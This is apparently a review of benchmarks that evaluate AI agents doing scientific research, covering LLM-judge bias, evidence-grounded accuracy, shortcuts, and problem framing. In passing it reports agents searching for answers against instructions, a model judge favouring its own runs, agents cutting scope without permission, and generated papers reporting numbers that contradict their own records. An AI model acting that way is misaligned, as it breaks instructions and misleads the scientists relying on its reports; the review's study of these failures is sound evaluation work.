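| Judge | Average overall mark | Mark for GPT-5.6 Sol | Mark for Claude Opus 5 | Models averaging 8 or more |
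|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 7.90 | 6.40 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 8.01 | 8.15 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 6.38 | 8.20 | 8.29 | 2 |

The three judges ranked the nine models in almost the same order, with a Kendall's W of 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings. But they disagreed about how good the work was. Sol rated 22% of runs fully successful and Qwen 49%, and the three judges split on 35% of runs. A laboratory can learn a lot from these rankings about which model to use, but whether the work seems good enough to rely on depends on the judge.

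The judges disagreed least on communication, which was the easiest to judge. Two judges' marks differed there by an average of 0.59 points, compared with 1.47 on scientific accuracy and 1.32 on honesty. Overclaiming was the fault they reported most often. At least one judge found it in 54% of runs, but all three found it in only 13%. This disagreement matters because scientific judgment includes deciding how much to conclude. The judges still rated their own confidence highly, with averages between 0.83 and 0.92 out of 1.

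Sol and Grok also graded their own work. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the scores the other judges gave the same runs, *K-Bench* finds that Sol gave its own runs an extra 0.83 points and Grok gave its own an extra 0.11. Sol leads Opus 5 by only 0.42 points in the combined results, and both of the other judges ranked Opus first. Sol may recognise its own style, or it may apply the same standards when it works as when it grades. The results don't show which explanation is right, but either would make the top of the ranking unreliable. The same concern applies to SciWorkBench, which also used Sol as its grader, although its far more specific rubrics leave less room for favouritism.

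A majority vote doesn't solve the problem in *K-Bench*. When two judges accepted a run and one rejected it, Sol was the dissenter in 93% of cases, so the vote mostly reflects Grok's and Qwen's verdicts. No human scored any of the runs, and Sol could be the only judge applying a scientist's standard.

### Agreement without correctness

In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) could compare their LLM judges with an answer key. Their benchmark, SpatialBench-Long, has 24 tasks in which an agent draws a conclusion about a tissue from measurements of gene activity at different positions in it. A program marks the final answer, and the judges separately use a rubric to score the agent's progress through the key decisions, such as choosing the right comparison or avoiding a known trap.

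Four judges scored 792 runs and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93 between any two judges. Their average score had a correlation of only 0.24 with whether the final answer was correct.

That correlation understates how well the judges did. Only 6% of the runs reached the correct answer, which limits how high the correlation can be. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would be only about 0.5 even if every correct run outscored every incorrect one. A fairer measure is how often a randomly chosen correct run outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one, which was 79% of the time. The judges can clearly tell better runs from worse ones, but about two thirds of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score had the wrong answer.

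Some of those runs may have been almost entirely correct until a mistake at the end. Diks and colleagues also acknowledge that their key can exclude valid conclusions they didn't anticipate. They therefore use the rubric scores to diagnose where agents go wrong and the program to determine the benchmark score. Given their results, the 0.93 can't be used as evidence that the judges are right. All four judges applied the same rubric, so they are likely to miss the same things if the rubric omits them.

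One panel of judges can agree more often than another and still be less accurate. Suppose three judges each grade about 80% of answers correctly. If their errors are independent, any two agree 68% of the time, and the majority is right 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they always agree, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Language models trained on similar text could easily share errors, for instance by rewarding a well-written answer that contradicts the data.

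Finding shared errors requires evidence from outside the panel. A designer can insert known mistakes into good answers and count how many the judges catch, or have scientists grade a sample without seeing the judges' scores. K-Dense's judges have to guess whether the scientist who sent each request would be satisfied with the result, so the company has the unusually direct option of showing some of those scientists the results and asking them.

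## Does a right answer show that the model used the evidence?

Even when an answer is correctly marked as right, the agent may have remembered it or ruled out the alternatives rather than getting it from the data. Zhang and Li found that Claude agents could answer most of a set of single-cell questions without any data. They tested whether answers depended on the evidence by changing the data behind each question and running the same agent again. If an answer depends on the evidence, it should change when the evidence does. They call this property evidence grounding.

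### Three edits to one dataset

One question asks which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the answer key lists PECAM1. Zhang and Li chose a simple statistic in advance to decide which option the data support. They took each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and counted the gene with the highest value as the supported answer. In the original file, that gene is PECAM1.

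They then made three edited versions of the file:

- **Intact:** they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors, which leaves the support for PECAM1 unchanged.
- **Removed:** they deleted PECAM1, so the file no longer shows which cells it is active in.
- **Reversed:** they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data now support PAX7.

Recalculating the statistic on each file confirmed that the edits had worked. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header, so Zhang and Li now run every version, including the original, through a program that removes such clues.

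When PECAM1 was deleted from the dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left", and received full marks under the benchmark's scoring.

Five models made 16 runs on this question, and all 16 answered PECAM1 on the original file. The edited files separated them:

| Runs | Answer with the gene deleted | Answer with the values swapped |
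|---|---|---|
| 3 (all by Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, with a statement that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 |
| 2 (both by GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1, with a claim of partial support | PAX7 |
| 11 (all the others) | PECAM1, with a claim of partial support | PECAM1 |

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine these results into a stricter score, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA):

EGA = Pr[a(E) = c and (a(E₀) ≠ a(E) or flag(E₀)) and a(E₁) = c′]

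Here a(E) is the agent's answer on the original data and c is the answer in the key. E₀ is the data with the evidence removed, and flag(E₀) means the agent says those data don't support an answer. E₁ is the data with the evidence reversed, and c′ is the option those data support. A correct answer counts only if the agent also flags E₀ and switches to c′ on E₁. On the tendon question, accuracy is 100% but EGA is 3 in 16, or 19%.

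Reading the record of one run would be much less work, but Zhang and Li prove that a marker can't tell from it whether the agent used the data, even if the record includes every line of code and every output. For any run, there could be two agents that produce exactly the same record on the original file but give different answers on the swapped file, because an agent's behaviour on one file doesn't determine what it would do on another. Given the swapped file, one would answer PAX7 and the other would stick with PECAM1, so only one is grounded. A marker who sees only the original run must give them the same mark.

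The proof is short because grounding is defined by what an agent would do with different data. A record can't prove that an agent is grounded, but it can still be evidence. An agent that calculates the right statistic and cites it is more likely to be grounded than one that never opens the file. EGA has the same limit, since an agent that reacts properly to two edits might not react to a third.

### Results on 18 questions

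The questions come from BAISBench, which bases its multiple-choice questions on the conclusions of published single-cell studies. Of its 193 questions, Zhang and Li found 22 that could be answered with a single statistic from the supplied data. They dropped four of these because the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer, leaving 18. Each model attempted every version three times.

| | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
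|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% with the data and 83% without it, but only 41% on EGA. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the drop. Shuffling the files left 98% of answers unchanged, the same share as running the agent again.

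After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude agents stated in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't decide the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. In a question about tooth decay, the edit removed all the samples with deep decay. Agents running on three kinds of software each reported that these samples were missing, but still gave the expected gene because of its known function. As with the faulty simulators in SciResearch-Eval, noticing a problem often didn't lead to a better answer. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the Claude agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

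Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from changing its answer when the evidence was removed, without saying that anything was missing. If EGA requires agents to say explicitly that evidence is missing, every agent scores between 17% and 28%. The reversed ranking isn't statistically significant with so few agents, but it shows that a laboratory choosing a model by accuracy could easily pick one that relies less on the data.

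### Hiding the gene names

Agents might fail to follow reversed evidence because they can't analyse it or because they already know what the answer should be. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the data and text of ten of the questions with a meaningless code.

Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so the agents could do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

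This is strong evidence that prior knowledge had been competing with the data, because the edits to the evidence were the same as before. Zhang and Li don't treat it as proof, since the codes also remove other cues that a name gives. With the names visible, agents also followed reversed data slightly more often on questions they had answered correctly without data (62%) than on the rest (57%), the opposite of what we would expect if prior knowledge were competing with the data.

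If the explanation is right, agents studying uncharacterised genes may follow the data better than the 61% suggests. Agents would be least reliable when new data contradict something well known, which is also when a discovery would be most surprising.

### Graders that penalise following the data

Zhang and Li used the same runs to test the graders. When the data were reversed, a run that followed the data should have scored higher than one that ignored them. The benchmark's own score ranked only 11% of these pairs correctly, counting ties as half. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about the same as LLM judges, at 12% and 10%, although they could read a condensed record of each agent's analysis.

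The test is harsh on the judges, since they received the original answer key with no indication that the data had changed. But judges in a real benchmark with a wrong key are in the same position. Four of the 22 BAISBench questions had an answer in the key that the data didn't support, so an agent that reported what those data show would probably have lost marks.

Three repairs helped, each addressing a different failure. The simplest was to add the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude agents never chose it on intact data. When the evidence was removed, they chose it in 57% of runs, and credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had given the expected answer about a deleted gene but called it "a low-confidence extrapolation". It abstained once it had the option. The option helped much less when the evidence was reversed,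 with credit for the original answer falling only from 30% to 21%. Reversed data do support an answer, so abstaining isn't the right response.

A second repair was to tell the judges to give a low score to any answer the agent's own analysis doesn't support, even if the answer matches the key. In 83% of pairs, Opus then preferred the run that followed reversed data, and Sol did so in 73%. Both judges still gave some credit to answers whose evidence had been removed.

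The last repair applies to GeneBench-Pro, where agents pass too rarely for the pass rate to show whether they respond to the data. Zhang and Li instead changed the data and checked whether an agent's answer changed in the same way as the true answer. In one problem, they swapped the case and control samples, which changed the true difference from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87. Both estimates failed, although Opus had responded correctly to the swap.

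Across four such problems, the Claude agents' answers changed correctly 53% of the time, and two runs on identical data agreed 47% of the time. The datasets were invented, so the models had little to remember about them. The models' main difficulty seems to have been getting a precise answer.

### When ignoring the data is reasonable

In another BAISBench question, Zhang and Li altered the data so that RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be active in the cone cells instead. Sonnet found RHO values of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, decided that the column was mislabelled, and answered "rods". EGA counts this as a failure, although Sonnet was right that something was wrong with the column. A biologist would probably also suspect the file before doubting such a well-established fact.

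Zhang and Li accept that distrusting the data can be reasonable but give evidence that distrust doesn't explain most of the failures. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in cell-type proportions, only slightly more often than other reversals (67%). And they doubted the data only when the data contradicted the expected answer.

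The most convincing of these replies is that the agents didn't mention any conflict, because a scientist who rejects a measurement should say so. But EGA doesn't distinguish an agent that openly challenges the data from one that silently ignores them. A better test would let agents report what the file shows and separately say whether they believe it.

Another objection is that the questions forced agents to choose. With PECAM1 deleted, an agent can check the other three genes, find that none marks endothelial cells, and conclude that the answer must be PECAM1. This is a sound use of the data if one of the options has to be right. Some agents explained that they had done this when the names were hidden, so they couldn't have relied on what they knew about the gene.

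About one in five of the Claude agents' correct answers fits this pattern of elimination. Counting those answers as grounded would raise the average from 41% to about 60%, still far below 95%. The forced choice therefore explains much of what happened when the evidence disappeared, but it doesn't explain why agents kept the original answer after the evidence reversed.

The sample is also small. When Zhang and Li resampled the questions, the 95% interval for how often Opus follows reversed data ran from 39% to 80%. They say the sample was limited mainly because they had to build and check each edit by hand and run an agent on every version. The result doesn't seem to depend on a few odd questions. Two questions allow a second defensible analysis, and leaving them out raises the share of runs that followed reversed data only from 61% to 65%.

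The 18 questions may still be unusually easy to answer from memory. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that without data, GPT-5, an older model, answered 53% of BAISBench questions but only 35% of the questions in HeurekaBench, whose designers checked each one by running code on the original data. The designers have an interest in this comparison, but it suggests that careful question-writing can make memory less useful. The comparison can't show whether any particular right answer came from the data.

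### Looking up, searching and guessing

An agent with internet access may find the answer online instead of remembering it. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes SciConBench, a set of about 9,100 questions whose answers come from Cochrane reviews, which summarise all the good evidence on a medical question. Agents are supposed to find and weigh the studies themselves, but the logs recorded agents searching for the Cochrane review that contained the answer, even though their instructions told them not to. Zhang and Li avoided this problem by cutting off internet access, and an audit of 2,944 runs found no sign of outside help.

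Models also take shortcuts on problems that involve no data. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define "solution hacking" as reaching the right answer by replacing an essential step with a guess, a search or a remembered formula in a problem meant to test derivation. A panel of three language models checked each solution for such shortcuts, and no model judged its own work. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Among correct answers to the competition and exam problems, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

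Some of these shortcuts could be considered legitimate. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tests nearby numbers until it finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because it replaces the number theory the problem was supposed to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right, and in research this would be an efficient method.

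The panel's verdicts are also uncertain. The panel agreed with human experts on 75.4% of about 300 solutions, but calling every solution legitimate would have matched the experts on 65%. Corrected for chance, the panel's agreement with the experts is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often the experts would have agreed with each other.

Ren and colleagues treat their shortcut rates as minimums because the panel missed 40 shortcuts and wrongly reported only 32. Whether they are minimums depends on how common shortcuts are. With the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut, and for each of seven of the eleven models, the panel flagged less than 23% of solutions. The rise in shortcuts with difficulty is large enough to be believable, but the rates for individual models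 could be too high or too low.

They also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. Under the strictest version of these instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the share of answers that were both correct and free of detected shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from correct answers that had used shortcuts, and the rest from apparently sound solutions that the models no longer gave.

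### What agents' records show

The log of a single run can show evidence that the agent apparently never used, though it can't prove that the agent used the rest. Ríos-García and colleagues looked for unused evidence in agents' logs. They collected more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, including identifying unknown ions, planning chemical syntheses and operating an atomic force microscope, but their figures on reasoning come from a sample of 626 logs.

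Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled these logs in two passes, reading overlapping stretches of 20 messages. In the first pass, it labelled the steps and supported each label with a quotation. In the second, it drew links between the steps, such as from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. Software then searched the links for patterns, counting evidence as ignored if no link led from it to a later judgment or hypothesis. By this measure, agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the logs. They revised a hypothesis after contradictory evidence in 26%.

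In one log, the agent had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the correct one, and said it would work out which of them matched the measurements. It then tested a structure that wasn't on the list and couldn't have been, because it has only 16 carbon atoms. The agent continued to guess structures one at a time.

Three experts checked the labels in 25 of the logs. They agreed with Claude on 95.7% of labels and links and with one another on 92.6%. The experts marked nearly everything correct, so their agreement by chance would also be very high, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.07 between them. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.85.

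The more serious problem is that evidence counts as "ignored" when a link is missing, but the experts apparently checked only the links that Claude had drawn. Claude was told to rely on explicit text and to omit a link when uncertain, so an agent that used a result without saying so would count as having ignored it. The 68% could therefore be too high.

A longer log gives an agent more chances to ignore something, so the 68% also doesn't measure how much of the evidence agents ignored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models and tended to make the most tool calls, yet 81% of its logs contained ignored evidence, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

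The 26% is easy to misread too. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output. But it is a share of all the logs, and some of them may have contained no contradiction to respond to. Claude revised a hypothesis after contradictory evidence in 41% of its logs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. (Another passage in the same appendix puts its revision rate at 4%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 26%.)

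Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better agent software won't fix these failures. The choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in performance, and the choice of software for 1.5%. But they tested only two simple kinds of software. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, which quickly helped with routine workflows. In tasks such as identifying a molecule, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

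According to Science News, research by Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and others shows that a model can write correct intermediate steps and still get the answer wrong, or the reverse. Labels based on what an agent writes may therefore miss what determined its answer.

### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can use its data, get a result that looks right and still misunderstand why it is right. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in 28 runs of a physics simulation. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice can distinguish muons from electrons. In seven runs, the agent got a result that looked right but defended it with a claim that its own data contradicted or that went beyond the conditions it had tested.

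Muons produce a sharper initial flash than electrons, but three agents independently concluded the opposite. The detector receives 37% of a muon's light within the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of an electron's. The agents had instead measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration, which at 10 metres was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons in their data. Electron events contain more light, including a few late arrivals that lengthen the event, so most of the light falls within its first quarter.

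The agents' measure separated the particles at 10 metres, and it would have been correct under an answer key based on that distance. But at 25 metres, the share was 51% for both particles. Eulig therefore proposes testing an agent's claim under conditions that differ from those it studied. This resembles Zhang and Li's method, except that it changes the experiment instead of editing the file.

Eulig also found that agents can follow evidence against a claim in their prompt. In five runs, the prompt said that electrons should produce a larger share of early light and asked the agent to measure that share. All five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, rejected the claim after seeing the data. The task directed them to the relevant measurement, whereas Zhang and Li's agents had to notice that the data contradicted what they had learned in training.

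Agents that rejected the false claim weren't always as careful about their own claims. One of the five then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified this by saying that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave a total spread of only 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

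## Do the scores say anything about how research problems are framed?

An agent can use all of its evidence correctly and still work on the wrong question. In the compound study, someone chose gene activity as the outcome, although cell survival may have mattered more. Almost every benchmark described so far would fix that choice in advance. A high score might still indicate good research judgment in general, but that conclusion needs evidence other than the score.

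### What would justify the reading

A laboratory that wants to use a benchmark to choose an AI system to direct a project should first check whether the tasks cover the decisions that directing a project involves. It should also check how systems solve the tasks, because a question about conflicting evidence measures little if a system can answer it from memory. The scores should agree more closely with other tests of judgment than with tests of other skills, such as writing code quickly. The most convincing evidence would be that systems with high scores went on to do better research.

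Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for this kind of evidence. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any, even though the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as a designer's suggestion that the tasks better reflected what users want. Of the papers, 35.2% compared their benchmark with a similar one, 32.4% with human performance and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

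About 22% of the papers didn't define the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, and 47.8% of the definitions in the other papers were contested, so roughly 59% of the benchmarks had no agreed definition. Research judgment would surely be another ability without one.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't cover most of the benchmarks in this field. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the review to support its claim that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That claim goes too far, because a benchmark with no published evidence of validity may still measure the right thing, although we have no good reason to assume that it does.

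### What the tasks leave open

The table shows which decisions each benchmark makes in advance and which ones an agent has to make.

| Benchmark | Question or goal given | Data, options and limits given | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | Research question | One dataset | Variables, data transformations, statistical model |
| GeneBench-Pro | Quantity to estimate | Data with planted faults | Data cleaning, method of analysis |
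| BoxingGym | System to learn about | A ready-made experiment, up to ten runs | Settings for each run, explanation |
| DiscoveryWorld | Task to complete | Simulated world with instruments | What to test and in what order |
| TasteVal | Score to improve | Task materials, 40 hours of computing | Experiments, which ideas to keep |
| Gamow's LabBench | Project already under way | Records up to a decision | Next step |
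| InquiTree | Topic | Subtopics and studies from one paper | What to explore, when to conclude |
| Sci∏vot | Project already under way | Project record, two plans | Choice of plan |
| BenchBench-Protocol | A scientist's request | Published protocol | Changes to the protocol, reasons |
| SciResearch-Eval | Properties to measure | Simulator, one experiment, four more to design | Experiments, which data to trust, stated ranges |
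| LifeSciBench | A scientist's request | Files in about half the tasks, one reply | Interpretation, recommendation, level of detail |
| SciWorkBench | Task and required outputs | Experimental data, sometimes a list of explanations | Analysis, conclusion |
| TASTE | Research questions | Two proposals | Which proposal is better |
| EDB-Bio | Hypothesis | Up to 16 related results | Probability that the hypothesis is true |

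None of these benchmarks scores an agent on choosing its own research problem or lets it replace the measure of success with a better one. TASTE comes close to scoring the choice of problem, since it has an AI judge which of two research proposals is better, but people chose the questions and Claude had already written the proposals. In InquiTree, an agent proposes its own subtopics but gets credit only for those that the paper's authors pursued.

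Agents have some control over the other framing decisions. An agent in BLADE chooses which factors to adjust for, and one in TasteVal chooses its own baselines. TasteVal agents also drop ideas that don't work, but they can't abandon the goal those ideas serve.

Some newer benchmarks leave more decisions to the agent. Wan and Zhu (2026) argue in *TwinLab-Bench* that selecting settings from a menu is easier than designing an experiment. They built 52 tasks from the records of real laboratories. The agent receives a laboratory's notebooks, raw data and interim conclusions up to some date. It then describes experiments in ordinary language and gets results from a second agent that has the full records. If the laboratory never ran such an experiment, the second agent produces results using programs fitted to the laboratory's data. In most tasks, the agent has to work out which of the laboratory's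 conclusions hold and how to test them, and in some the correct answer is that nobody could settle the question within the budget.

Recognising that a question can't be answered with the available resources is part of framing. But the agent starts with a question from the laboratory, and the answer key comes from what the laboratory later found. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 45.0 out of 100, while replaying a route taken from the records scored 97.8. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2. Its most common error was accepting a mechanism without running a test that could rule out the alternatives.

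Two other benchmarks test whether agents stop when they should. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), an agent reaches points where it should continue, change course or halt. In one sequencing task, some samples fail and each batch is left with only treated samples or only controls, so no analysis could separate the effect of the treatment from that of the batch. Three agents made nine attempts in total and correctly halted every time. With detailed instructions, GPT-6 Astra halted in 22 of the 24 cases where it should have and in none of the 102 where it should have continued.

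These results are impressive, but the instructions state the thresholds for stopping. When the instructions no longer stated the consequences of crossing a threshold, the three agents halted correctly on 17 of 24 first attempts, down from 20, a difference that could easily be chance. A scientist deciding whether to abandon a project usually has no such threshold and has to judge how many more failures would be informative.

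*SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) gives agents a fixed goal, which is to find the best growing conditions during a simulated year in a greenhouse with four compartments. The agents decide what conditions to try, which measurements to read and whether to stop a crop early. Three inexpensive language models ran the greenhouse as two batches, with every compartment on the same schedule, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. Agents evidently don't always change course when they are free to. The models ended close to a standard grower's settings and clearly behind a conventional optimisation program that started from those settings.

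The same division appears outside benchmarks. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in laboratories, lists six workflow decisions that machines can take over, including how to prepare a specimen and which experiment to run next. It explicitly excludes the scientific objective from the list, treating it as an input from a person or institution.

### Approval, agreement and prediction

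Expert approval is the easiest evidence of validity to collect. OpenAI asked 453 reviewers who had not written the LifeSciBench tasks to assess them. Almost all had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience. Liu and colleagues report that 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work, 98.1% that they tested the appropriate reasoning and expertise, 96.5% that they had a sound scientific basis, and 96.6% that they were strong test items.

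Reviewers' 98% approval is good evidence that the tasks look like real work to people who do it. It is much weaker evidence about the scores, because a realistic task can have a rubric that rewards long lists, and a reviewer who approves of a task has not checked whether better scientists would earn more points. LifeSciBench could test this by having experienced scientists and new graduate students answer the same tasks. If the experienced scientists didn't score clearly higher, the reviewers' approval would be little reason to trust the scores.

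Evidence about how agents solve tasks is scarcer, and Zhang and Li's edited files provide the most thorough example. Wan and Zhu ran a simpler check by removing the budget for experiments. Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model then passed none of the tasks, so agents can't do well on TwinLab-Bench from memory and the supplied records alone. This result supports a claim about using experiments to reach conclusions, but not one about choosing questions.

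Agreement between benchmarks is hard to assess because few of them test the same models under the same settings. Where the models do overlap, their ranking changes between benchmarks. Opus 5.5 has a higher multiplier than GPT-6 Astra on TasteVal, ties with it on Gamow's LabBench, and falls far behind it on SciResearch-Eval at default settings. Each benchmark might correctly measure a different part of judgment, or the differences might come from reasoning effort and chance. Either way, a laboratory can't substitute one benchmark's score for another's.

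In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite contradictory results from two benchmarks with similar methods, CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench. They infer that at least one of the benchmarks doesn't adequately measure the intended ability. It's also possible that the two measure different abilities, and that neither is a good measure of the broad ability people assume both measure.

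Even strong agreement between benchmarks could be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Two benchmarks would rank models similarly even if one tested judgment and the other tested programming. A designer would have to show that scores on judgment tests agree more closely with each other than with scores on programming tests.

The evidence on whether these scores predict results in a working laboratory is the weakest. A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that compares any of the scores with such later results. Liu and colleagues say that LifeSciBench scores are not "a direct estimate of downstream research impact", and suggest that future work compare them with studies of AI in live research. Rowstron and Chadha also say that their virtual worlds are not real laboratories. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) currently gives agents recorded or simulated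 results, but a connection to a physical laboratory is planned. Edison Scientific, which developed LABBench2, also names the physical laboratory as a direction for future tests.

Results that AI systems have produced in real laboratories are hard to attribute to a model's judgment. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 experiments, the project cut the cost of making a fluorescent protein to $422 per gram, compared with an earlier record of $698. The biggest improvement came in the round when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data analysis tools, but the team also switched to a better DNA template and a better cell extract in that round, so it's impossible to tell from the result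 alone how much GPT-5 contributed.

A proper test of whether benchmark scores predict laboratory results would have several models run comparable projects with the same materials. This would be expensive, and a small study would be largely inconclusive. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark scores and laboratory results, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one. The models would also have to be similar in general ability, or the study might only show that newer models are better.

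### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to open research than any benchmark in the table. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers. An agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue, the parts it must keep fixed and the conditions for success. It then does the research and writes the follow-up paper.

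About half of the directions are exploratory. In one, the question is how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its result fails. In another, it is where a plasma theory's predictions stop matching a detailed simulation. The agent has to work out which experiments would answer such questions, because there is no single number to improve.

Nobody knows the answers in advance, so the scientists specified what a successful paper would have to establish. GPT-6 Astra grades whether the work is honest, is complete and meets the scientist's conditions. None of the 135 papers from nine agents passed all three checks. Of these, 114 failed the honesty check, most often because the paper didn't match its own code (90 papers) or reported numbers that contradicted the records (85). Astra did best on honesty, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but it was grading its own work.

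A result of zero may make the agents look further from success than they are, because a single missed criterion fails a paper. Astra met 84% of the criteria about content and completeness. If an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 20 such criteria, it would meet all of them only 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, Astra met the scientist's conditions for success on 4 of the 15 papers. Many failures also concerned paperwork, since 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation.

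Paperwork doesn't explain every failure, because 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Nobody had pursued these research directions before, so it is unclear how well a person would do or whether all the conditions can be met.

The choice of direction was deliberately left to scientists. Lee and colleagues point out that when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. With the direction fixed, a failure must come from the execution, unless the conditions made success impossible. The benchmark therefore shows that current agents can't yet be trusted to carry out a scientist's idea from start to finish, but it can't show whether they would have had a good idea themselves.

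The benchmark records some framing decisions but can only count them as failures. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 21, the agent had cut the scope without permission by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or narrowing the objective. They accept that such changes can be reasonable in research. In 34 of the 64, the agent identified a requirement it hadn't met and carried on regardless.

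GPT-5.6 Sol's new method, for example, beat an existing one on one split of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. It also did worse on all three materials used to test transfer. After many attempts to improve the method, Sol wrote a paper reporting these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a mistake because Sol stopped pursuing the stated objective. A supervisor might agree, or might think that the method had failed and that writing up a clear negative result was the best use of the remaining time. Deciding between these views requires judging whether the direction was still worth pursuing, but the benchmark's design had already settled that question.

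### Whether framing can be tested

Bisht and colleagues consider choosing a problem different in kind from solving one, because it involves weighing theoretical importance, practicality, the needs of a field and the resources available. In their example, the search for solid battery electrolytes, software can propose materials with almost any property a user specifies, but someone has to decide whether conductivity, stability or the difficulty of manufacture is holding the field back. An agent could score perfectly at improving conductivity even if the real obstacle was that no factory could make the material.

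They also argue that AI distorts the choices people make through what they call the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and come to treat everything else as unimportant. As evidence, they cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% narrowing in the range of topics studied. AI may not have caused the narrowing, since scientists who adopt it may differ from those who don't. The study is also only indirect evidence of how an agent would choose problems, because it looks at choices made by people.

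Laboratory tests of AI are also skewed toward what is measurable. OpenAI tested models on Gibson assembly, a common method for joining pieces of DNA, partly because it has "a clear optimization function". That is a sensible reason to choose a test, but a set of tests chosen this way will underrepresent research where it is unclear how to measure success. Branford and Kraft add that developers build systems to compete on prominent benchmarks, so they may also give less attention to whatever the benchmarks omit.

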